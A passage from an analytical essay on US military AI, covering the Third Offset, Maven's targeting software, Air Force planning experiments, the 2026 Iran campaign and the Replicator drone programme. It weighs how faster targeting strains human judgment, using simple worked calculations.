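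Human control over attacks raises another difficulty. Work told the Brookings audience that a human would make every offensive decision to use lethal force. Later in the discussion he compared autonomous weapons to American naval pilots off Saipan in the Second World War, whose commander had told them to attack an aircraft carrier if they found one, otherwise a battleship, then a heavy cruiser, and so on. Work said that an autonomous machine would get the same kind of orders, with perhaps seven choices in order of priority, and would "go out and hit one of them". In his view a human was still in control, because a human had designated the targets and set the priorities.

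Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that searches an area for any ship on such a list would probably count as autonomous, because nobody has selected a particular ship or group of ships. The two statements are consistent only if writing the list counts as making the decision. Letting the weapon choose which listed ship to attack is delegation, though it may be acceptable in mid-ocean, where a carrier is hard to mistake for anything else. But Work's example did not involve missile salvoes or cyberattacks, so the promise about lethal force was already looser than the exception for machine speed suggests.

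### The argument from chess

Work used chess to argue that a person with a machine would do better than a machine alone. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, a transcript from November 2015, he recalled that the computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. He thought a 2005 tournament was more important, in which two amateurs with three personal computers won the $20,000 prize against grandmasters and supercomputers.

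This was freestyle chess, in which players may consult any computer they like. People often call these teams centaurs, after the half-human, half-horse creatures of Greek myth. The winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, were far weaker players than the grandmasters, but they were good at comparing several programs' suggestions and choosing which positions to examine further. The programs of 2005 still misjudged some kinds of position, and a careful person could notice when they did.

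That is much harder now. Rating lists for chess programs put the strongest, such as Stockfish, at about 3,600 points, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two scales are not directly comparable, because programs and people mostly play different opponents. Taken at face value, a gap of 700 points gives the weaker side an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)) ≈ 0.02,

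or about two points in a hundred games. Someone who overrules such a program will usually be choosing a worse move. The human partner has the best chance in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs. People there still choose openings and decide which lines the computer should study, but nearly every game between leading players ends in a draw. The centaur's advantage over the machine alone has all but disappeared.

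Work's own examples also included a machine that chose its moves without a human partner. In Brussels, he mentioned that Google's AlphaGo had just beaten a master of the board game Go in four games out of five, several years earlier than he had expected.

The same thing can happen outside games. Suppose a machine identifies 1,000 vehicles and a person checks its answers. The person catches 80 per cent of the machine's mistakes but also wrongly overrules 5 per cent of its correct answers. If the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the person corrects 80 mistakes and introduces 45, so the team does better than the machine alone. If the machine is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, the person corrects 16 mistakes and introduces 49, so the team does worse, even though the person is as skilled as before. With these invented figures, the team does worse than the machine alone when the machine's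 error rate is below about 6 per cent.

This is awkward for a doctrine that defends human control as a way to improve performance, because once the machine is good enough, the same argument favors removing the person. Work came close to accepting that conclusion at Brookings. He wanted commanders to consider a machine's advice and then use their own experience, and he said that if they were simply going to follow its recommendations, the force might as well "go automatic". His later chapter sets a low bar for handing over a decision, requiring only that the machine be faster than a person and no worse.

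The calculation assumes that all mistakes matter equally. If each of the 16 mistakes that the person corrects would have killed civilians, and each of the 49 that the person introduces only lets a tank escape, most commanders would keep the person. They should do so if they consider the first kind of mistake more than about three times as bad as the second. Someone has to decide how much worse it is, because the error rate does not measure that.

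### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) base their reply to military automation on this distinction in *Artificial Intelligence in War*. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, which correspond to the four stages of Boyd's OODA loop. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, such as whether a shape on a radar screen is a tank. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth.

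The column of forty vehicles from the first section shows the difference. Let p be the probability that a vehicle is a tank, V the value of destroying a tank and C the cost of hitting a civilian lorry by mistake. On a simple reckoning, an attack is worthwhile if

pV > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (V + C).

If hitting a lorry is nine times as bad as destroying a tank is good, the commander should attack only if the probability that the target is a tank, p, is at least 90 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99 per cent. Better sensors and software can improve the estimate of p, but radar data cannot show how good it would be to destroy a tank (V) or how bad it would be to hit a lorry (C). The law of war cannot be reduced to this calculation, because it also restricts what a commander may attack.

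Goldfarb and Lindsay, an economist and a political scientist, argue that easier prediction makes judgment more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter, because a force with more predictions has more decisions to make about how to respond to them. They see the same pattern in guided weapons, which allowed smaller forces to do more damage but required more complex command and control. Hasik likewise notes that the Second Offset hardly changed the structure of fighting units, while the headquarters above them became much more sophisticated to handle the information.

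Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that machines can take over where people can state their judgment in advance. Iron Dome is a good example, though not one they use. Everyone agrees that a rocket heading for a town is worth stopping and one heading for an empty field is not, so an official can set the rule once and the machine can apply it thousands of times. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect full automation mainly in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals clear, and they leave strategy and command to people. The dangerous combination is a clear goal with poor data. In their example, an autonomous weapon mistakes civilians or friendly troops for the enemy and fires on them.

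Their scheme also explains what happened in chess. Both players can see the whole board, and the rules fix the value of a win, a draw and a loss, so a person could help only with prediction, and machines became better at it. Neither the centaur victory of 2005 nor the later decline of centaurs is therefore good evidence about whether war needs people. Work gave a better argument for needing them at the Reagan forum, when he said that automated systems rely on old data while a thinking opponent keeps changing strategy.

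Goldfarb and Lindsay emphasize that last point. If software becomes good at solving one problem, a capable opponent will try to change the problem. An enemy who knows that a network looks for columns of tanks can disperse them, feed the network false data or move among civilian traffic. It can also target the judgment of the people in charge, through disinformation or by exploiting disagreements between allies. They argue that greater use of AI could make wars longer and less decisive, which is close to the opposite of what advocates of speed expect.

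The argument explains well why armed forces need human judgment, but it is less convincing on whether they will make room for it. A rise in the value of judgment does not create more trained people or give them more time. If a machine proposes ten times as many targets and the staff stays the same size, the staff must either give each target a tenth of the attention or write a general rule and let the machine apply it. Goldfarb and Lindsay consider that kind of automation safe only when the rule fits the cases. In a longer article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), they recognise part of the difficulty when they say that good data and clear judgment may be missing in war.

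Their account of AI is also dated. In 2020 they could describe nearly every success of machine learning as a success of prediction. Language models can now draft plans, compare courses of action and generate arguments about what an outcome is worth, so they can imitate much of what the essay reserves for people. This weakens the claim that machines lack the skill. The claim about authority holds up better, because even if a model suggests values for V and C, a government still has to decide whether it wants its forces to act on those values, and answer for the result.

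Lindsay (2023) adds that armed forces adopting AI will probably need more formal procedures to make it work, and will tend to use it in more orderly settings. He warns that administration could become too complex to manage and that suffering could go unnoticed in long, limited conflicts. If he is right, automation may spread most easily in wars that seem to be under control.

### What became of the strategy

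The Third Offset lasted about three years as an official programme. Work promoted it through two groups he created in late 2014, a formal panel on advanced capabilities and deterrence and an informal "Breakfast Club". Both wound down in 2017, the year he left office. James Mattis, who became defense secretary in January 2017, talked about innovation but did not use the term "Third Offset", according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?*.

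Gentile and colleagues found it too early to say whether the Third Offset had offset Russian and Chinese capabilities. They considered it a success in shaping the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which adopted many of its ideas, and in bringing the Pentagon closer to Silicon Valley. But they thought the strategy would be hard to call a success if it meant relying on a few technologies, such as AI and autonomous vehicles, to change the military balance.

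The two successes show that Work persuaded his own department, which is an achievement in a large bureaucracy. They provide little evidence about whether teams of humans and machines fight better. Gentile and colleagues allow that the Third Offset may not even have directly caused the change in thinking. They also point out that the strategy assumed the first two offsets had succeeded.

Hasik, who taught at the National Defense University, makes a more basic criticism. He writes that a good strategy needs "an economical theory of victory", an account of how the country will win at a price it can afford. He thought the Third Offset had a list of technologies instead. It was not obvious that AI would make up for an opponent's numbers or for the width of the Pacific. A missile battery with 40 interceptors, for example, can stop at most 40 missiles, however quickly its software chooses targets,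 and each interceptor may cost more than the missile it destroys.

It was also unclear who would gain most from the technology. American expeditions depend on ports, big airbases, aircraft carriers and large stockpiles of supplies, which are all good targets. Hasik suggests that if cheap, intelligent weapons become available to everyone, China might end up offsetting the United States. He compares the risk to Britain's launch of the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906. The ship made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, and so almost gave Germany hope of catching up.

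Hasik's alternative was to use geography. The United States could stop China's seaborne trade from a distance, rather than fight its way towards the Chinese coast, and wait for the economic damage to bring about a stalemate. This would need no new technology, but a blockade would take a long time to work and would do little in the meantime for an ally facing invasion.

It would also leave people more time to decide. A crew stopping a cargo ship far from China can check its papers and ask for orders, while a crew within range of hundreds of missiles may have half a minute. Governments therefore create some of the pressure to delegate when they decide to fight close to a well-armed opponent, long before anyone chooses the software.

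The Pentagon kept the plan to fight forward and kept investing in AI. In 2017 Work set up a team to build software that could search video from surveillance drones, because human analysts already had more of it than they could handle. The project became known as Maven.

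## How faster targeting turns human decision time into the bottleneck

Software like Maven shortens the steps before and after a commander's decision to approve an attack. The commander can still take as long as before, so those few minutes make up a growing share of the total time.

### How ten minutes become the largest delay

Suppose a force needs 60 minutes to find and identify a target, 10 minutes to decide whether to attack it and 20 minutes to strike. It then buys sensors and weapons that work ten times faster, but the commander still needs 10 minutes to decide.

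| | Older equipment | Sensors and weapons ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Find and identify | 60 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Decide | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Strike | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total | 90 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Decision as a share of the total | 11% | 56% |
| Total if a machine decides instantly | 80 minutes | 8 minutes |

With the older equipment, handing the decision to a machine saves 11 per cent of the time, and few commanders would accept much risk for that. With the newer equipment, it more than doubles the pace. In general, if the whole sequence takes T minutes and the decision takes D, removing the decision multiplies the pace by T / (T − D), which is 1.125 in the first case and 2.25 in the second. The ten-minute decision also limits what better equipment can do. Even if finding and striking took no time, the sequence would still take ten minutes, one-ninth of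 the original 90.

Whether this matters depends on the target. A bridge will still be there after 18 minutes, but a missile launcher may drive off after 15. The older force misses that launcher whether or not a person decides, because its sequence takes 90 minutes with the decision and 80 without it. The newer force misses it if a person decides but hits it if a machine decides. Better equipment has therefore created a class of targets that the force can hit only by removing the human decision or making it much shorter.

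In 1991, American forces had to hunt for the lorries from which Iraq fired Scud missiles. Satellites could narrow down the launch site, but processing the intelligence, passing it on and getting aircraft into the air normally took several hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File*, and by then the launcher had always moved. Deliberation took up little of that time, so a machine that decided instantly would not have got aircraft there soon enough. Before the 2003 invasion, the Air Force rehearsed a much quicker sequence with a team dedicated to such targets. Iraq fired no Scuds in that war, though it may have had none left.

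A force can also use the time it saves to deliberate longer. With the newer equipment in the table, a commander could deliberate for an hour and the sequence would take 68 minutes, less than the original 90. Faster sensors give commanders more time to think if the target does not move and their superiors do not demand a faster pace.

### Time for each decision and decisions per day

Decision time is the time between someone presenting a target and a person approving or refusing the attack. Throughput is the number of targets a force can process in a given period. The two can vary independently, so high throughput does not prove that nobody had time to think, although people often treat it as proof.

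A force that strikes 1,000 targets in 24 hours strikes one every 86 seconds on average. If one officer had to approve them all, each would get less than a minute and a half. But reviewers can work side by side. The number needed is the number of targets per hour multiplied by the hours spent on each, so half an hour per target requires

(1,000 / 24) × 0.5 ≈ 21 reviewers

working at any moment. Three eight-hour shifts would bring the total to about 63 people, a small number beside the thousands who fly, arm and maintain the aircraft for a campaign of that size.

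Too few reviewers can make human judgment look slower than it is. If ten targets arrive together and one officer needs ten minutes for each, the last decision comes after 100 minutes, 90 of them spent waiting. Ten officers would finish all the reviews in ten minutes. A headquarters could therefore train nine more officers instead of delegating the decisions to a machine.

Extra reviewers need access to the intelligence and the authority to reject a strike, and somebody still has to notice when many strikes that each looked reasonable add up to a campaign that nobody would have approved. Adding reviewers also does not help against the sea-skimming missile described earlier, because a ship's crew has about 30 seconds to respond however many officers are on the bridge. Armed forces can therefore ease the pressure from a high volume of decisions by hiring more people, but against a single fast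 threat they have to choose between delegating the decision in advance and staying out of range.

### How the Maven Smart System works

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces Project Maven to Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence colonel. Cukor joined Work's Third Offset group in 2016 and persuaded him to concentrate on AI. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. The software that commanders now use, the Maven Smart System, is one product of the wider project.

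*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes how the system is used to carry out a strike. The system first collects data, which can come from sensors such as drone cameras, satellites and radars. In 2024 Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources. Image-recognition software then looks for possible targets and draws a yellow box around each one on the user's screen. The user selects a box, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack the target, using time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one and orders the strike, and the software passes the request to whoever has to approve it. Afterwards the user checks the damage through the same sensors.

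A language model layered on top of these systems answers questions in ordinary English, looks for patterns among thousands of detections and suggests courses of action. Anthropic's Claude did this work at the start of the Iran war, though the Pentagon has since moved to replace it. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The claim comes without a description of how the speedup was measured.

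Much of the time Maven saves was spent on gathering and moving data rather than on judgment. Cukor recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Removing that work is a clear improvement, and it could leave analysts more time to check whether a target is what it seems.

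Even so, a user can carefully examine every yellow box and still never consider a vehicle that the software failed to mark. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that commanders will increasingly respond to a machine's priorities instead of to unfiltered information. Commanders have always relied on other people's summaries, as in the tank-column example, but a human analyst can explain an omission when asked, and different analysts make different mistakes. One image model may repeat the same mistake in every headquarters that uses it.

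Accuracy matters as much as speed. In earlier tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training data. Current models are probably much better. CSIS maintains that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but offers no error rates to support this.

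The Pentagon wants Maven at the centre of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to link the sensors, headquarters and weapons of all the armed services and their allies. The plan is in effect the Third Offset's battle network. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, gave Maven a permanent place in the budget, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every regional command already used it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

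The wider plan is less advanced than these numbers suggest. GAO found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide it and had not set goals for measuring progress. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* adds that Maven was built to show where the enemy is, not to plan missions, keep friendly aircraft apart or direct thousands of drones. The Army, Navy and Air Force are each building separate networks for those tasks. Maven has mainly shortened the first step in the table, and a strike may still have to wait for an aircraft or for another service's computers.

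### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that about 20 people using it matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in U.S. history.

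The comparison concerns labour, and a cell that does the same work with a hundredth of the staff has not necessarily made any single decision faster. Probasco does not break the result down into finding, deciding and striking. She designed the study to explain how the corps built the software, and deliberately left out details of how it performs in operations. Her evidence comes from interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and from watching one development exercise. Many of the people interviewed had reason to be proud of the system. Exercises, even live-fire ones, also lack an enemy trying to hide among civilians.

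Even with those limits, a saving of this size could relieve much of the pressure from volume, because the Army could reassign some of the freed staff to check targets. Army leaders instead hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they chose and those they dismissed. If all 20 people in the cell did nothing but review targets, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. With a staff of 2,000, each could get two hours. No software yet lets a small staff review that many targets carefully unless the machine does most of the reviewing.

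Soldiers still contributed things the software could not. For example, they noticed that changes in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, and worked with its developers to improve it. This required people who knew what the algorithm's output should look like and had time to check it.

### Battle plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has tested AI on a later step in the sequence, choosing how to attack. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments bring software companies and military crews together in Las Vegas for two weeks at a time. The companies watch the crews work, write tools to help them, and run the tools in simulated battles.

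| Experiment | Task | People without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Draw up courses of action for unfamiliar problems | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans workable | Under 1 minute, 97% workable for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify, match a weapon and plan, in one chain | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six taskings in the same time |

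In DASH-2, the machines produced plans about 400 times faster than the crews, according to a calculation in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the plans would not have worked. For example, Major General Robert Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. That choice looks sensible to anyone who has not checked the forecast, so finding the mistake takes an expert and some time.

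The Air Force's own account is more positive. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of its valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. This fits with Claude's remarks, because crews working under pressure also produce bad plans. But the software produces far more plans than a crew does. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who looked at each one for ten seconds would need 50 minutes per problem, three times as long as a crew took to write three plans by hand, so the officer will look at only the few that the software ranks highest.

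*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, by Henley, reports a DASH-3 result of 97 per cent for the machines and 48 per cent for people, but this compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, described further limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers chose problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and gave them about 20 pages of new documents and an hour to work under stress. The crews could not use the classified networks and data they knew, while the company with the best tool had reworked all the spreadsheets and text so that its software could read them. None of the tools was ready for real operations, and drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model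 of planning.

The organisers also simulated the weather by hand because their simulation could not fully include it. DASH-3 therefore provides little evidence about whether the tools still made the kind of error Claude described in DASH-2.

In MASH, the companies' tools passed their results directly to one another, which comes closer to a whole kill chain. One captain gave the figure of five or six taskings, comparing the tool with the team's work a week earlier, so practice may explain part of the gain. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported the result while the Air Force was still analysing its data. Linking the tools removes the pauses in which a person would have looked at one tool's result before the next tool used it. If the first tool mistakes a lorry for a launcher, the second can choose a suitable weapon and the third can plan a sound attack,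 but on the wrong target.

Together, the experiments provide good evidence that AI drafts plans much faster than people do, and some evidence that the best tools draft better plans when the problem is unfamiliar and the data are clean. They provide less evidence about how quickly a person can decide that a plan is right.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces used the same technology in the war with Iran. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours after the war began on 28 February 2026, and Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's judgment that AI helped make this possible. According to Stanley in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar, satellite and other data into one picture, identified the unit best placed to hit each target, and proposed routes and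 munitions.

The figure of 86 seconds measures how often the force struck a target, and is almost no evidence of how long anyone spent deciding to strike it. Two days later, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the attack the result of months, and in some cases years, of planning against these targets (IANS, *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*). Officers could therefore have approved many of the first day's targets long before the first aircraft took off.

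The pace fell after the first day. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total at about 6,000 targets after 13 days, and its 6 April edition put it at more than 13,000. That is roughly 420 targets a day for the 12 days after the first, then 280 a day for the next 25, or one every five minutes. At the later rate, six reviewers working around the clock could have spent half an hour on each target. Fewer of these targets could have come from the prepared list, so decisions about them probably had to be quicker, but the totals do not show how many reviewers there were or how long they took.

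CSIS describes the first day of the Iran campaign as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The baseline for that figure is unclear, and a similar increase was expected without Maven just before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An Air Force planner predicted then that guided weapons, stealth and better planning would let American aircraft strike about ten times as many targets in the first day or two as they had in 1991. Maven very likely reduced the labour needed for the Iran campaign, but nobody has separated its contribution from that of the aircraft and the long preparation.

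There is better evidence that speed helped in a less controversial use, warning aircrews of threats. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, an analysis by an Air Force officer, reports a general's claim that AI cut the time needed to send these warnings from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A half-hour delay in warning a pilot about a missile battery could be fatal, while turning away from a battery that does not exist only wastes some fuel. It therefore makes little sense to wait for a person to confirm the warning.

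A mistaken strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children, and press reports blame outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI, among other causes. There is little sign so far that AI targeting has made such mistakes rarer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which rose after Maven was introduced. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so the rise does not show that Maven caused the harm.

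### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the war, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". He argued that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". Companies release better models every few months. A force that adopts them quickly can learn from using them and improve them "faster than the enemy can adapt", while a force that spends a year on approvals goes to war with old software. Hegseth concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

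The orders require the department to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in law. Exercises that make no real use of AI face a funding review. Seven leading projects must report how quickly they deploy software, along with "operational cycle-time metrics".

Most of this concerns how fast the military adopts AI, not how fast it decides to attack. A headquarters could install a new model within 30 days and still give its commander an hour for each target. But one of the seven projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". If its managers have to show a shorter cycle every month, they will eventually reach the situation in the right-hand column of the table, where the person takes up more than half of the remaining time. The strategy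 also calls for measures of "mission impact", which could in principle include mistaken strikes, but it requires neither a count of them nor a minimum review time. Its unclassified text doesn't cover who should approve an attack, though the separate directive on autonomous weapons partly does.

Hegseth does not estimate either of the risks he compares, and he does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for whether a system does what people intend. A model that misunderstands its instructions may waste a few hours of someone's time if it is summarising travel rules, but it can kill people if it is ranking targets, so one answer to the trade-off is unlikely to suit both uses.

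Hegseth has a stronger case against slow procedures. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, found that permission to run new software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer, and that the services don't formally recognize one another's test results. Doing so would save months without reducing safety. In a speech reported by Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth also listed barriers in "test and evaluation" among the things his department was "blowing up". Cutting testing itself is harder to justify, because faults like the cloudy-weather error in DASH-2 will be revealed only in testing or combat.

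### When a slower decision is better

John Boyd did not think a fast OODA loop was enough. In his later briefings he treated orientation, the second step, as the most important, because it shapes what people look for, what they decide and how they act. He did want people to act quickly, often without stopping for a formal decision, but he expected them to manage this because they had trained together and shared an accurate understanding of the situation. A side that misunderstands the situation will reach the wrong action sooner if it speeds up its loop.

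The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the ship's crew, already fighting Iranian boats, believed it was diving to attack. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators blamed overwhelmed people. Faster data would not have corrected the crew's mistake. Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which copies existing procedures can speed up such errors.

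Waiting helps when it brings better information. Take the earlier reckoning in which p is the probability that a vehicle is a tank, V is the value of destroying a tank and C is the cost of hitting a civilian lorry. Suppose a drone can settle the question in ten minutes, and let q be the probability that the target escapes in the meantime. Attacking now is worth pV − (1 − p)C on average. Waiting and attacking only if the target proves to be a tank is worth (1 − q)pV. Waiting is therefore better if

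q < (1 − p)C / (pV).

If hitting a lorry is nine times as bad as destroying a tank is good, and the commander is already 95 per cent sure, the right-hand side is about 0.47, so the commander should wait unless the target has at least a 47 per cent chance of getting away. The calculation assumes that the drone's second look is always right and that the tank does no harm during those ten minutes. If the tank is about to fire on friendly troops, the case for attacking at once is much stronger.

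In November 1979, screens at the American air-defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and concluded within minutes that the warning was false. A few minutes were enough because they could check the warning against a source that did not depend on the same system.

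Extra time may achieve nothing without such a source or some willingness to doubt. In August 2021, an American drone crew in Kabul followed a white car for about eight hours, then killed ten civilians, including the driver, an aid worker they had mistaken for a bomber. Each new observation had seemed to them to confirm their belief. A rule that only required a minimum decision time would not have prevented this, but someone assigned to argue that the driver was innocent might have.

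The Air Force's experimenters seem to have drawn a similar lesson. After a later DASH experiment, Ohlund said that future battle management would involve more than reacting faster, and that crews would now face ambiguous problems with no perfect answer (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*).

Speed can also mislead the people who direct a whole war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, maintained that it achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days. In July, however, he reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted". In late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. A slower campaign might have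 done no better, and there was none to compare. But by July the campaign was short of targets worth striking, a problem that software for finding and processing targets faster could do little to fix.

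## Large numbers of uncrewed weapons and the shortage of operators

Faster targeting is of little use to a force that runs out of weapons. For decades the United States bought small numbers of very capable ships, aircraft and missiles, and in a war with China it could lose them faster than its factories could replace them. Since 2023 the Pentagon has tried to add thousands of cheap uncrewed vehicles and weapons, but it has been less clear about who will operate them.

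### From a few excellent weapons to many cheap ones

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator initiative in August 2023. She said China's biggest advantage was mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." Breaking Defense reported that she promised to counter it "with mass of our own". The Pentagon planned to field several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. They would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough for a commander to accept losing them.

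The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) gives three reasons for buying large numbers of uncrewed weapons. A force that spreads its strength over many vehicles loses less with each hit. The enemy also has more trouble finding and destroying them all. Finally, each vehicle should cost less than whatever the enemy uses to stop it, a comparison officials call the cost exchange.

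If each of the 40 interceptors in the missile battery described earlier costs $1 million and each attacking drone costs $50,000, stopping 40 drones costs the defender $40 million and the attacker $2 million. The defender may still find this worthwhile if the battery protects a $2 billion ship. The greater danger is still running out of interceptors. Guns or cheap interceptor drones would ease both problems, so the attacker's cost advantage may not last.

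*Move Fast and Scale*, an insider history by Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, describes how the idea arose. One of their advisers, Michael Horowitz, had long argued for "precise mass", meaning large numbers of accurate weapons. Lanchester's square law explains the appeal: ten drones can match one aircraft that is a hundred times as effective as each of them, provided all ten get into the fight. Hicks also wanted to overcome resistance inside the armed forces. She had watched the Navy turn a planned carrier-based attack drone into a refuelling tanker, a role that did not threaten anyone's job.

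### What Replicator delivered

Hicks had promised thousands of systems in the field by August 2025, and Replicator missed that target by a wide margin. T.S. Allen, who had directed the first part of the programme until earlier that summer, said that his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and that thousands more were on contract and still coming off the assembly line, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret. Maher's *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (2025) reports that Allen maintained the goal had been on track when he left.

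The programme's supporters reply that the larger aim was to teach the Pentagon to buy new technology quickly. Hicks and Sherman point out that the core of the programme and its funding survived a change of president and party. But they are judging their own work, and a programme can survive without producing useful weapons. Still, putting thousands of new systems on contract in two years is fast for the Pentagon, and the planners expected to spend only about $500 million a year.

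The weapons themselves are harder to judge. They include the Switchblade 600, which circles before diving on a target, and the Altius drone described earlier. The Congressional Research Service questions whether the chosen systems have enough range for the Pacific and can cope with its weather. It also asks how many people the services would need to operate thousands of them. The Pentagon hired seven companies to supply software for autonomy and control, which suggests it did not expect to provide a pilot for each vehicle.

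### A larger budget and a new command

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) took over Replicator's work in 2025. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group for the following budget year, up from $225.9 million. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports this as an increase of 24,070 per cent. Much of the increase comes from how the spending is counted. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines spending on all uncrewed systems, including training and maintenance. A better comparison is with the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems a year earlier, a figure given in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). By that measure, the request still grew roughly fourfold.

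Only $1 billion of the request is in the ordinary budget. The rest depends on reconciliation, a special procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority, so the Pentagon may not be able to buy everything it wants. In October Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion this way, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026).

Part of the money would go to software. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, described DAWG as a "pathfinder" that works with companies to test drones and "orchestration tools", which are programs that coordinate many machines.

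On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth drew on Ukraine's experience, which he thought showed the value of being able to adapt rather than of any one type of drone. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Its leaders are Owen West, a former energy trader who ran the Pentagon's innovation unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL.

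The command's approved mission, set out in their memo of 30 November, includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange". Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, adds that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the services are to create careers in robotics. Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reports that the start-up money also depends on a reconciliation bill whose passage was in doubt in late October.

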